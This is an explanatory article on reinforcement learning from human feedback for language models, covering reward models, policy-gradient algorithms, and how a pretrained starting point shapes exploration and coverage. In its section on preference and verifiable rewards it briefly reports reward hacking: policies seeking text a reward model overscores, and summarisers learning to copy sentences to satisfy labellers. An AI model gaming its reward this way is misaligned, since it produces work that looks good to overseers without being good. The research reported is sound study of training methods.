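# Reinforcement learning from human feedback on language models: how a pretrained starting point changes exploration and credit assignment

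## Background: training a language model on rewards

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of the text it produces. People compare alternative responses to the same prompt, a second model learns from these comparisons to give responses a numerical score, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) applied this method to a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) used it to turn OpenAI's much larger GPT-3 into InstructGPT, and its pipeline remains the usual reference point.

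In reinforcement learning, which is older than language models, an agent acts, receives a reward, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Researchers developed many of the standard algorithms for agents that start out behaving randomly. A language model has already trained on an enormous amount of text before it receives its first reward, and this pretraining explains much of what is unusual about RLHF as a form of reinforcement learning.

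### From raw text to a scored response

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary (GPT-2's has 50,257). Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. To generate a response, we sample a token, append it to the text, and repeat until we sample a special end marker. In reinforcement learning, a policy, written $\pi$, is any rule that assigns probabilities to actions, so a language model is already a policy whose actions are tokens.

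Pretraining sets those probabilities by making the tokens of a huge body of text as likely as possible:

$$\max_\theta \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts; $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $x_{<t}$ is everything before it. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and does not reliably answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) prompts Llama 3.1 405B Base with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model continues with George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, a deadline in an internet gambling act and facts about calendar years. Tülu 3 405B, which has also gone through the later training stages, gives two sentences about Bush and stops. The later stages changed how the model uses a fact that was already available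 after pretraining.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the next-token objective but trains the model on prompts paired with good example responses, and only the response tokens count towards the objective. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write and judge responses, and their SFT data covered about 13,000 prompts. Reinforcement learning usually begins from an SFT model, but Ziegler and colleagues started their summarisation runs from the pretrained model. The term "starting model" covers both cases.

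Demonstrations are expensive, and for qualities such as tone or tact there may be no single right answer to demonstrate. Comparing two answers is easier than writing a perfect one. It is also easier than grading: Ziegler and colleagues found early on that people struggled to give consistent absolute scores. So the next stage collects comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues showed labellers between four and nine responses to a prompt and asked for a ranking, which yields up to 36 pairs per prompt, and did this for about 33,000 prompts. They then trained a reward model, a language model whose final layer outputs one number $r(x,y)$ for a prompt $x$ and response $y$. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

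$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

When two responses have equal scores, a person is equally likely to prefer either. A response that scores one point higher has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that scores three points higher has a 95% chance. Training minimises $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$ averaged over the pairs, where $y_w$ is the response that the labeller preferred. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, point out that such data can identify only differences between rewards, since adding 10 to every score would fit the comparisons equally well. Ouyang and colleagues removed this ambiguity by shifting the scores so that the labellers' demonstrations averaged zero.

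The reward model's score is only a rough measure of how good a response is. Labellers on the InstructGPT project agreed with one another about 73% of the time. In a cross-validation experiment, reward models predicted the choices of the labellers they had trained on with 72% accuracy, and those of other labellers with 70%. The models therefore matched a labeller's choices about as often as another labeller would, but they were wrong often enough that a response can score well without being good.

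The last stage requires no human review. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 further prompts without human labels. For each prompt, the policy generated a response, the reward model scored it, and an optimiser adjusted $\theta$. Developers can then collect new comparisons of the improved policy's responses and retrain the reward model. In one of Ziegler and colleagues' summarisation tasks, labellers preferred the policy trained with new comparisons 71% of the time over one whose reward model was trained only on the original model's text.

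### One action or many

Reinforcement learning requires a definition of the agent's actions, and for text there are two. *CPGD* (2025), a paper on training stability, calls them *token-level* and *response-level*.

| | Token-level | Response-level |
|---|---|---|
| State | The prompt plus the tokens so far | The prompt |
| Action | The next token | The whole response |
| Next state | The old state with the new token appended | None: the episode is over |
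| Reward | Zero until the end, then one score | One score |

The token-level description is a Markov decision process, the standard formal model of an agent moving through a sequence of states. The response-level description is a contextual bandit, named after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. The agent sees a context, pulls one arm and gets one reward. Each possible response is an arm, so even the 24-token continuations in Ziegler and colleagues' experiments on style give roughly $10^{113}$ arms with GPT-2's vocabulary.

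Under two conditions the descriptions come to almost the same thing. One is that transitions are deterministic. As Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, stress, the next state is simply the current text with the chosen token on the end, so all the randomness lies in the policy. Compare a card game. A player who committed to every move before the deal would do badly, because the cards carry information that arrives along the way. In text generation nothing arrives along the way. The tokens determine every state in between, and picking them one at a time gives exactly the same distribution over responses as picking the whole response at once:

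$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $T$ is the response's length. *REBEL* (2024) uses this property to treat the entire sequence as a single arm.

The other condition is a terminal reward, which comes only when the response is complete. The reward still to come is then the same after the third token as after the three-hundredth. Reinforcement learning often discounts later rewards, but Lambert notes that virtually no RLHF implementations do, because the score belongs to the whole response. The logarithm of the product above is a sum over tokens, so raising the probability of a good response means raising the probability of each of its tokens in its context, all with the same weight.

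*RL in Name Only?* (2025) concludes from this that the sequential decision process collapses into a bandit, and that GRPO, a popular algorithm, becomes equivalent to a kind of supervised fine-tuning on the model's own filtered responses. The objective does reduce to that of a bandit, but an algorithm can still use the token-level description to estimate which tokens mattered. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) similarly says that the bandit view removes any need to explore the environment's dynamics, while the token view leaves room for more informative intermediate rewards. Researchers mix the two views in practice. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, call their setup a "bandit environment" but apply penalties token by token. The equivalence to a bandit fails once a model calls a search engine or runs code halfway through a response, because something outside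 the policy then contributes to the next state.

### The objective and its gradient

The standard objective for the reinforcement learning stage is

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

$\mathbb{E}$ means the average over prompts $x$ from the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ and responses $y$ that the policy generates. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is normally a frozen copy of the starting model. The logarithm compares how likely the response is now with how likely it was at the start. Its average over the policy's own responses is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, so the term is called the KL penalty. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If a response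 has become ten times as likely as it was at the start, the logarithm is 2.3, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the response needs 0.23 points of extra reward to offset the penalty.

Ziegler and colleagues gave several reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from piling all its probability on one response. It keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model learned to judge. In their style tasks it was also part of the task definition, since labellers judged only style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic. (The objective has an exact optimum, which is the reference model's distribution with each response reweighted according to its reward.)

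Maximising $J$ presents a difficulty. The parameters affect the reward only through which responses the policy happens to sample, and sampling a token isn't an operation one can differentiate. REINFORCE, an algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992, gets around this with the identity $\nabla\pi = \pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, which turns the gradient of an average into an average that samples can estimate:

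$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\,(R(x,y) - b)\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big]$$

$R(x,y)$ is the bracketed quantity in the objective, the reward minus the penalty. The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the direction to move the parameters to make this response more likely. The factor in front of it sets how far to move and, if negative, reverses the direction. This calculation doesn't require a derivative of the reward, so the reward can be a neural network's score or simply whether a program passed its tests.

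The baseline $b$ estimates the expected reward, and $R - b$ is the advantage, how much better the response did than expected. Subtracting $b$ changes the noise in the gradient but not its average, provided $b$ doesn't depend on the response being scored. The average stays the same because the probabilities of all responses sum to one, so pushing them all up by the same amount cancels out. One convenient method is to sample several responses to each prompt and use the average reward of the others as the baseline for each response. This is the leave-one-out baseline, and the algorithm that uses it is called RLOO. Suppose four responses to one prompt earn the following rewards.

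| Response | Reward | Average of the other three | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.3 | 0.5 | +0.8 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.6 | +0.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.8 | −0.4 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.8 |

Without a baseline, all four weights are positive, so the update pushes up every response, including D. The larger weights on A and B win out only over many samples. With the baseline, a single batch raises A and B and lowers C and D. Comparison data don't determine the overall level of the rewards, so a reward model could add 10 to all of them. The raw weights would then be 11.3, 11.0, 10.4 and 10.1, and the update would push almost equally toward whichever four responses were sampled. The advantages would not change. When rewards are simply right or wrong, a lone success among four responses has an advantage of 1 and each failure has −1/3. If all four fail, their advantages are zero and the prompt contributes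 nothing to the reward part of the update.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm that Ziegler and Ouyang and their colleagues used, adds two pieces of machinery to this. The first is clipping. Generating responses is slow, so one would like several gradient steps from each batch, but after one step the batch is slightly off-policy, meaning that it comes from an older policy than the one in training. PPO therefore tracks the ratio $\rho_t$ between a token's current probability and its probability at sampling time, and maximises the average of

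$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)$$

where $A_t$ is the token's advantage and clip confines the ratio to the stated range. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token with positive advantage and an original probability of 10% gets no further push once it reaches 12%. PPO's other addition is a critic, a further model that predicts from a partial response $s_t$ the reward still to come, $V(s_t)$, and so supplies a different baseline at every token. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) combines its predictions. It computes at each token the surprise $\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$, with $r_t$ the reward at that token, and sets $A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\delta_{t+2} + \dots$ At $\lambda = 1$ and without the KL terms, the sum collapses to the final reward minus $V(s_t)$. That is unbiased but noisy, since everything sampled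 later affects it. At $\lambda = 0$ only the change in the critic's prediction across one token remains, which is much less noisy and wrong wherever the critic is wrong. Lambert gives 0.95 as a common default, at which a surprise 100 tokens later counts for 0.6% of its size. All this means holding up to four large models in memory, and in the preference-reward experiments of Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, plain REINFORCE did better than PPO.

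Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced for mathematical reasoning, keeps PPO's clipping but drops the critic. It samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward, divides by the group's standard deviation, and gives every token in a response the resulting advantage. For the four responses in the table, the advantages are 1.26, 0.63, −0.63 and −1.26. Lambert shows that without the division, GRPO's advantages would equal the leave-one-out advantages up to a constant factor. The division gives extra weight to prompts on which the responses nearly all succeed or nearly all fail. For example, a single correct answer in a group of sixteen gets an advantage of 3.9, whereas subtracting the mean alone would give 0.94. GRPO also usually puts the KL penalty directly into the loss instead of the reward.

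### Preference rewards and verifiable rewards

None of these formulas depends on where $r(x,y)$ comes from. In RLHF, it comes from a reward model trained on human preferences. Since DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in 2025, much of the research has instead used verifiable rewards, which come from automatic checks such as whether the final answer to a mathematics problem matches the known one or whether code passes its unit tests. Lambert treats preference training and training on verifiable rewards as separate stages of current practice, with the first mostly shaping style and other qualities that are hard to specify, and the second improving performance on tasks that can be checked automatically.

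The two kinds of reward fail in different ways. A reward model returns a graded score for almost any text, including text unlike anything it trained on, where the score may mean little. A policy trained against it will find such text if it scores highly. Basing the reward on human judgement does not guarantee the intended behaviour either. Ziegler and colleagues' summarisers, trained on 60,000 comparisons, learned to copy whole sentences from the source article, possibly because some labellers checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy. A check on a final answer is much harder to exploit on the point it checks, but it is typically all or nothing and ignores the reasoning that led to the answer. No such check exists for most of what people ask of a language model. Lambert also reports that many training runs with verifiable rewards drop the KL penalty. A finding about exploration or stability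 under one kind of reward may therefore not hold under the other, even when the algorithm has the same name.

### Starting from fluent text and starting from random play

The formula for the REINFORCE gradient is the same whether training starts from a pretrained model or from random weights. An agent that learns a video game from scratch starts with random weights, so at first it presses random buttons. Ahmadian and colleagues argue that PPO's safeguards suit that kind of start, and that a pretrained model differs because it concentrates its probability on a few plausible tokens at each step.

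Exploration means trying varied behaviour to discover what earns reward. The game agent may play for a long time before it scores a point, and until then its gradient contains no information about what to do. A language model that sampled tokens at random would be even less likely to earn reward, because there are $10^{113}$ ways to write 24 tokens. A pretrained policy avoids most of this search because nearly everything it samples is readable text on the subject of the prompt, and some of it may already be good. But it could also miss good responses to which it assigns low probability, so the starting model may limit what training can discover.

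Credit assignment means working out which actions caused the reward. Many games give points along the way, so the agent can connect a reward to the last few seconds of play. A language model may get a single reward for thousands of tokens. But the game agent has to learn all of its behaviour from reward, while most tokens in a language model's fluent response were probably fine before reinforcement learning began. It is not obvious whether training needs to identify the few tokens that affected the reward, or whether it can give every token equal credit and use enough samples to average out the noise.

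A pretrained starting point also changes the consequences of unstable training. If a bad update ruins a randomly initialized agent's policy early in training, the agent can start again with little lost. A bad update to a language model can damage abilities that took an immense amount of computation to acquire, and the damaged policy then generates the responses for the next round of training. Ahmadian and colleagues expect such updates to be rare, arguing that a strong starting model makes the gradients less noisy and the updates smaller. Their evidence comes from training on preference rewards with a KL penalty, which leaves open whether training is as stable over long runs on verifiable rewards without one.

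## How a fluent starting model narrows the search

### Where exploration comes from

The reward for a response can affect training only if the policy samples that response. Exploration in RLHF is usually just this sampling, because the standard algorithm does not steer the policy towards responses it has not produced before.

Reinforcement learning has more deliberate ways to explore. Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, mention methods that estimate how useful a state or action would be for exploration, and methods that add noise to the policy's parameters instead of its actions. RLHF mostly does without them. The nearest thing it has to an exploration bonus is the KL penalty, which Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, describe as an entropy bonus. That is only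 half of what the penalty does, because its average value splits into two terms:

$$-\beta\,\mathrm{KL} = \beta\,H(\pi_\theta) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The first term is the policy's entropy, so it rewards spreading probability over many responses. The second penalises any response that has low probability under the reference model, and neither term rewards a response for being new.

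The policy being trained also generates the data used to train it. If pretraining or fine-tuning narrows the range of responses the policy produces, there is a smaller range of responses to learn from.

### The size of the search space

Take a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a response of 100 tokens. There are $32{,}000^{100}$ such sequences, or about $10^{450}$. Pretraining doesn't rule any of them out, since every token keeps some probability at every position, but it makes the probabilities extremely unequal. Entropy measures how evenly probability is spread over the possible next tokens:

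$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A uniform choice among 32,000 tokens has an entropy of 10.4 nats, and one nat is the entropy of an even choice among about 2.7 tokens. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, call this effective number of choices per token the branching factor. They define the effective number of responses as the exponential of the total entropy. At one nat per token that gives $e^{100}$, or about $10^{43}$.

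These $10^{43}$ sequences are roughly what information theory calls the typical set. Each has a probability near $10^{-43}$, and together they make up nearly everything the policy generates. Starting from a fluent policy cuts the space by a factor of $10^{407}$, but it still leaves far too many responses to try one at a time.

Training doesn't need to try every possible response. It needs to find an acceptable one, and most prompts have an enormous number of those. The benefit of pretraining is that it puts a large share of the policy's probability on acceptable text. If that share is a third, about one sample in three is acceptable, even though the policy will almost certainly never write the same 100 tokens twice.

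Uniform sampling and the fluent policy can be compared by the average number of samples each needs to get a first success. If each sample succeeds independently with probability $p$, the first success comes on attempt $k$ with probability $(1-p)^{k-1}p$, and the average of $k$ is $1/p$. For uniform sampling, we make the very generous assumption that there are as many acceptable responses as sequences in the fluent policy's typical set. The values of $p$ for the fluent policy are illustrative.

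| Sampling | Chance of success $p$ | Expected samples until first success | Chance of a success in 16 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform over all tokens | $10^{-407}$ | $10^{407}$ | Effectively zero |
| Fluent policy, easy prompt | 0.3 | About 3 | 99.7% |
| Fluent policy, hard prompt | 0.01 | 100 | 15% |
| Fluent policy, very hard prompt | $10^{-6}$ | 1,000,000 | 0.002% |

The wait for a good response depends on the starting model's coverage, which is the probability it gives to good responses and varies from prompt to prompt. The wait can be long even when the model is fluent, as the last row shows, because a policy can repeatedly write readable, well-organised proofs that are wrong.

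Waiting for a success applies best to verifiable rewards, where a failed response receives no reward. A reward model scores every response, so even four mediocre answers with different scores provide a direction for the gradient update. The policy can then improve gradually, and only responses much better than any it currently writes take a long time to appear.

### How concentrated the probabilities are

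Measurements on real models are fairly close to the round figure of one nat. Ahmadian and colleagues examined a Llama model after supervised fine-tuning, before they trained it on preference rewards for dialogue. From the second token onwards, it put about 60% of its probability on the most likely token and over 90% on the top 16, out of a vocabulary of 32,000. Its predictions for the first token were much less certain.

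Whole responses can still vary a lot when the probability at each token is concentrated on a few choices. If every position had exactly those probabilities, the chance of drawing the top token 100 times in a row would be about $10^{-22}$, and a 100-token response could contain nearly ten tokens from outside the top 16.

Entropy also varies widely between positions, which an average doesn't show. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, measured the entropy of more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B, an Alibaba reasoning model, generated on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard school competition. At just over half of the positions, the entropy was below 0.01 nats, meaning the top token had more than 99.8% of the probability. Only 20% of positions had an entropy above 0.672, roughly that of a coin toss between two tokens. The uncertain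 positions tended to hold words that set the direction of the argument, such as "however", "suppose" and "thus", while the near-certain ones held word endings and fragments of code or formulas. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) reports a similar split, in which the 60% of tokens with the lowest entropy contribute almost nothing to the total entropy.

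Nearly all exploration happens at a minority of positions. Wang and colleagues contrast this with traditional reinforcement learning, which often draws every action from a bell curve of preset width, making each action about equally random. Qwen3-8B is a finished reasoning model, not a starting point, but the pattern seems to exist before reinforcement learning. When they trained the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on verifiable rewards, the highest-entropy positions after training overlapped by more than 86% with the base model's.

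Supervised fine-tuning causes much of the narrowing. Yang, Li and Holtzman measured the branching factor on a story-writing task at successive stages of one publicly released training pipeline. The last column below shows each branching factor raised to the hundredth power.

| Stage | Branching factor | Effective number of 100-token responses |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4.05 | $10^{61}$ |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 2.35 | $10^{37}$ |
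| After PPO | 2.17 | $10^{34}$ |

These numbers come from sampling only the tokens that make up the top 90% of the probability, so the true numbers are higher. In this pipeline, SFT narrowed the policy by a factor of about $10^{24}$ before PPO began, and PPO narrowed it by a further factor of only about a thousand. How much each training stage narrows the policy varies between models. In the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, SFT cut the branching factor by 15%, and direct preference optimisation, a method that learns from comparisons without a separate reward model, cut it by 26%. In the 7-billion-parameter version, SFT had the larger effect.

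Yang, Li and Holtzman suspect that a comparatively short stage of fine-tuning can narrow a model so much because the narrow continuations are already in the base model, and fine-tuning mainly teaches it to begin in a way that leads into them. To test this, they generated text with a 70-billion-parameter Llama base model, using a much smaller fine-tuned model to supply a single word wherever the base model's top choice had low probability. Most of these interventions came early in the response, and the base model's branching factor fell. This supports their explanation but doesn't prove that fine-tuning works the same way internally.

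### Early attempts from weak starting models

Researchers tried reinforcement learning on text well before large pretrained models existed, with discouraging results. In *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) trained small networks to write headlines, translate from German and caption images. Their rewards were BLEU and ROUGE, automatic scores that count word sequences shared with a reference text, rather than human preferences or checks of correctness.

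REINFORCE from a random policy never converged in a reasonable time. The proposed explanation was the random model's high perplexity, which is roughly the number of words a model is effectively choosing among at each step. A random model's perplexity is about the size of the vocabulary, or about 10,000, while a good model trained on one of the datasets had a perplexity of 50. Over 25 words, the random model is effectively choosing among $10^{100}$ sequences, and the trained model among about $10^{42}$.

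The MIXER method first trained the model on ordinary next-word prediction, then introduced reinforcement learning gradually, starting at the end of each sequence. At first, REINFORCE trained only the last two or three words, and next-word prediction trained the rest. The reinforced section then grew by two or three words at a time until it covered the whole sequence. Compared with next-word prediction alone, MIXER raised the translation score from 17.7 to 20.7 and the headline score from 13.0 to 16.2. It worked because the policy was already reasonable before it had to learn from its own samples.

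Choshen and colleagues doubted that REINFORCE could correct a model's remaining errors, even from a trained starting point. In a simulation with realistic starting probabilities, one target token earned a reward of 2, the ten initially most likely tokens earned 1, and all others earned nothing. REINFORCE made the target the most likely token within 100,000 steps only if the target had started in second place. For targets that started below fourth place, any rise was hard to see even after a million steps. Their actual translation model ranked the reference word first in about two thirds of contexts, but in the rest it ranked the word fourth or lower about half the time.

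In a stronger test, they compared a BLEU-based reward with a constant reward of 1, which contains no information about translation quality. Training with the BLEU-based reward raised the model's BLEU score from 30.31 to 30.73, and training with the constant reward raised it to 30.72. They argued that updates reinforce whatever the policy samples, and it mostly samples tokens that were already likely, so the distribution becomes more peaked. That alone may improve BLEU. When they subtracted a baseline to make the average reward zero, the gain disappeared.

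Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, tested this explanation by changing the sampling temperature. Temperature $\tau$ raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales, so values above 1 flatten the distribution and values below 1 sharpen it. They found that gains in BLEU did not track increases in peakedness. For example, rescaling the rewards improved BLEU without making the policy more peaked than ordinary policy-gradient training did. When they adapted a model to an unfamiliar kind of text, less exploration worked better.

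The reply weakens the claim that the reward was irrelevant, but it does not refute the simulation. The simulation, however, makes the problem harder than it is in RLHF. Choshen and colleagues assumed exactly one best token at each position, because translation systems train against a single reference. A reward model that scores whole responses can score many different wordings highly, so a good response need not depend on any one low-ranked token.

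In *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing?* (2022), Ramamurthy, Ammanabrolu and colleagues proposed an algorithm that narrows the search directly by masking unlikely tokens during training. At each position, the policy can choose only from the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability, under a periodically updated copy of the policy, reaches a threshold. This gives up some exploration on the assumption that nearly all the discarded tokens are bad.

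Even with larger models, the starting point could still determine the outcome. Zheng and colleagues attributed PPO's sensitivity to its settings partly to "inefficient exploration in word space", and their attempt to run PPO without supervised fine-tuning failed. But supervised fine-tuning is not strictly required, since Ziegler and colleagues had already trained summarisers on preference rewards directly from a pretrained model.

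Ahmadian and colleagues argue that the early failures of REINFORCE on text came from random or weak starting models, and so are little evidence of how it performs with strong ones. This fits the MIXER results well, but it fits those of Choshen and colleagues less well, because their model was already competent and the difficulty was with the words it got wrong.

### Starting directly from a base model

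In 2025, researchers often trained models on verifiable rewards without SFT. DeepSeek's work on R1 had introduced "zero RL", or reinforcement learning that starts from a base model. Wang and colleagues applied it to Qwen3 base models of three sizes, using DAPO, a variant of GRPO that drops the KL penalty and skips prompts whose sampled answers are all right or all wrong. With this standard recipe, the 32-billion-parameter model averaged 55.8% accuracy on the 2024 AIME, and the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 33.3%.

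The same method failed on the Llama-3.1-8B base model. Early in training, the model answered only about 1% of the training problems correctly and often repeated words. The researchers had to go back to SFT, fine-tuning the model on 10,000 correct solutions generated by Qwen3-32B before running reinforcement learning on the remaining problems. Its AIME scores were still so low that they considered the Llama results less convincing than the Qwen results.

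The rarity of correct answers accounts for at least part of the difference. If every problem had a 1% success rate, 85% of groups of sixteen responses would contain no correct answer, and DAPO would learn nothing from them. SFT can raise that rate, and so can a good prompt. Wang and colleagues prompted the Qwen models to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box. They didn't investigate why the Qwen base models needed no more help than that. The two model families differ in many ways, including their pretraining data. Experiments on early pretraining checkpoints can test more directly how much pretraining is enough.

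These runs show that RL can work from a base model that already solves some of the problems. They used verifiable rewards for mathematics, so they don't show whether preference training can work without SFT for an assistant that must answer questions helpfully and then stop.

### What a concentrated policy misses

The concentration of probability that makes good responses common also makes unusual ones rare, whatever their quality. A batch of $N$ samples misses a response of probability $p$ with probability $(1-p)^N$, so it takes about $3/p$ samples to have a 95% chance of seeing that response at least once. *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2026) makes this point about verifiable rewards. In its analysis, correct answers that the batch misses reduce the expected improvement from each update, and it concludes that sampling enough to cover the rare ones would take a prohibitive amount of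 compute.

Narrowing the search matters because some low-probability choices are good ones. Kim and No (2026), in *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, found this for the first token of responses to grade-school mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave its most likely first token an average probability of 0.653 and its twentieth most likely 0.000013, about 50,000 times less. Forcing the response to begin with the twentieth token instead of the top one lowered accuracy only from 87.7% to 85.4%. With eight samples per prompt, the twentieth token would begin a response for about one prompt in 10,000.

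These openers are words such as "First" or "Let", but every later token depends on them. The continuations differed in meaning even after Kim and No removed the first token from the comparison. Later training seems to strengthen the model's preference for particular openers. The base version of Gemma4-31B spread its probability over several first tokens, and its accuracy fell when it started with the less likely ones. The instruction-tuned version put nearly all the probability on one token, although the choice hardly affected its accuracy. The effect of later training may also explain why the first token was so uncertain in Ahmadian and colleagues' Llama model, which had been through only SFT, though the tasks were different too.

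Raising the temperature to sample rare openers more often also makes every other token more random. Kim and No calculate that at a temperature of 2, the twentieth opener would still appear in only 1.4% of groups of eight. If a solution contains 500 near-certain tokens that have to be right, and the higher temperature gives each a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of getting them all right is below 1%. When Wang and colleagues varied the temperature separately for different tokens, extra randomness at the uncertain positions helped or did little harm, but elsewhere it could produce nonsense. They suspect that this makes a general entropy bonus, common in other reinforcement learning, a poor fit for language models.

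Kim and No instead changed only how the first token is chosen, spreading the choices evenly over the policy's own top candidates and sampling later tokens normally. With GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this raised average accuracy over four harder mathematics tests from 37.6% to 43.8%. The size of this gain is uncertain because three of the tests have only 30 or 40 problems each, and the improvement on them comes to eight more problems solved in total. On the one large test, with 500 problems, accuracy rose from 72.0% to 73.6%. The direction of the effect was consistent across the models they tried, which is better evidence than the size of any single gain.

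Training on the policy's own samples also affects which tokens the trained model prefers. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compared models before and after training on verifiable rewards, at the positions where their probabilities differed most. Only about 5% of the new top tokens at those positions had a probability below 1% in the base model after training with DAPO, and close to none did with another recipe, SimpleRL. Reinforcement learning had mostly promoted tokens that the base model already produced fairly often. Still, a sequence of such tokens can be very unlikely. If a response depends on ten choices, each with a 2% probability under the base model, the probability of the base model making all ten is about $10^{-17}$.

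## Coverage: what the starting model must already be able to produce

### The coverage coefficient

To measure coverage, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, compare the starting model with the policy that training aims for. Their coverage coefficient is the largest ratio between the two:

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \max_{x,y} \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

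Here $\pi^*$ is the policy that maximises the KL-penalised objective, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model. Foster and colleagues interpret the coefficient as roughly the number of responses one must draw from the starting model to get a high reward by chance, so a large coefficient means poor coverage.

The optimal policy multiplies each response's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and the starting model is correct with probability $p$, this gives

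$$C_{\text{cov}} = \frac{e^{1/\beta}}{1 - p + p\,e^{1/\beta}}$$

| Starting success rate $p$ | $C_{\text{cov}}$ at $\beta = 0.1$ | Optimal policy's success rate | $C_{\text{cov}}$ at $\beta = 0.05$ | Optimal policy's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.3 | Over 99.9% | 3.3 | Over 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 99.6 | 99.6% | 100 | Over 99.9% |
| $10^{-6}$ | 21,600 | 2.2% | 998,000 | 99.8% |

With a weak penalty, the coefficient is close to $1/p$, the average number of samples needed to get a first success. A stronger penalty caps it at $e^{R_{\max}/\beta}$, where $R_{\max}$ is the range of the rewards, because no response's probability can increase by more than that factor. At $\beta = 0.1$ the cap is about 22,000. The very hard problem then has a smaller coefficient only because the target is lower, since even the optimal policy gets the problem wrong 98% of the time.

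### Fluency, pass@k and next-token loss

Fluency describes nearly everything a model writes, while coverage concerns particular responses that may be a tiny part of it.

Pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled responses is correct, is closer to coverage but isn't the same. For a single problem it equals $1-(1-p)^k$, where $p is the probability that one response is correct, so it can be used to estimate $p$. Researchers usually report its average over many problems, which can hide how $p$ varies. Suppose one model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, while another solves every problem half the time. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but with sixteen samples the first model stays at 50% and the second exceeds 99.99%. The first model's responses to any given problem are either all correct or all incorrect, so they would give GRPO no training signal. Pass@k also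 counts correct final answers reached by bad reasoning.

A low next-token loss doesn't guarantee good coverage either. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, define a coverage profile that makes the difference precise:

$$\text{Cov}_N = P_{y \sim \pi_D}\left[\frac{\pi_D(y \mid x)}{\hat\pi(y \mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

Here $\pi_D$ is the distribution that the training text comes from, and $\hat\pi$ is the trained model. $\text{Cov}_N$ is the probability that a response drawn from $\pi_D$ is at least $N$ times less likely under $\hat\pi$ than under $\pi_D$, so lower is better. Best-of-N sampling draws about $N$ responses from the model and keeps the best. Chen and colleagues prove that if we replace $\pi_D$ with a policy that does some task well, the reward this method loses relative to that policy matches $\text{Cov}_N$ up to constants. For reinforcement learning, they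 say only that researchers think some form of coverage is necessary.

Up to a constant, next-token loss is the average of $\log(\pi_D/\hat\pi)$, while coverage depends on its tail. Suppose model A gives every good response a third of its proper probability and puts the rest on bad ones. Model B is almost perfect on 95% of responses but makes the other 5% a million times too rare. The average is 1.10 for A and 0.64 for B, so B has the lower loss. But $\text{Cov}_{16}$ is zero for A and 5% for B. If that 5% contains the correct solutions to hard problems, A is the better starting model.

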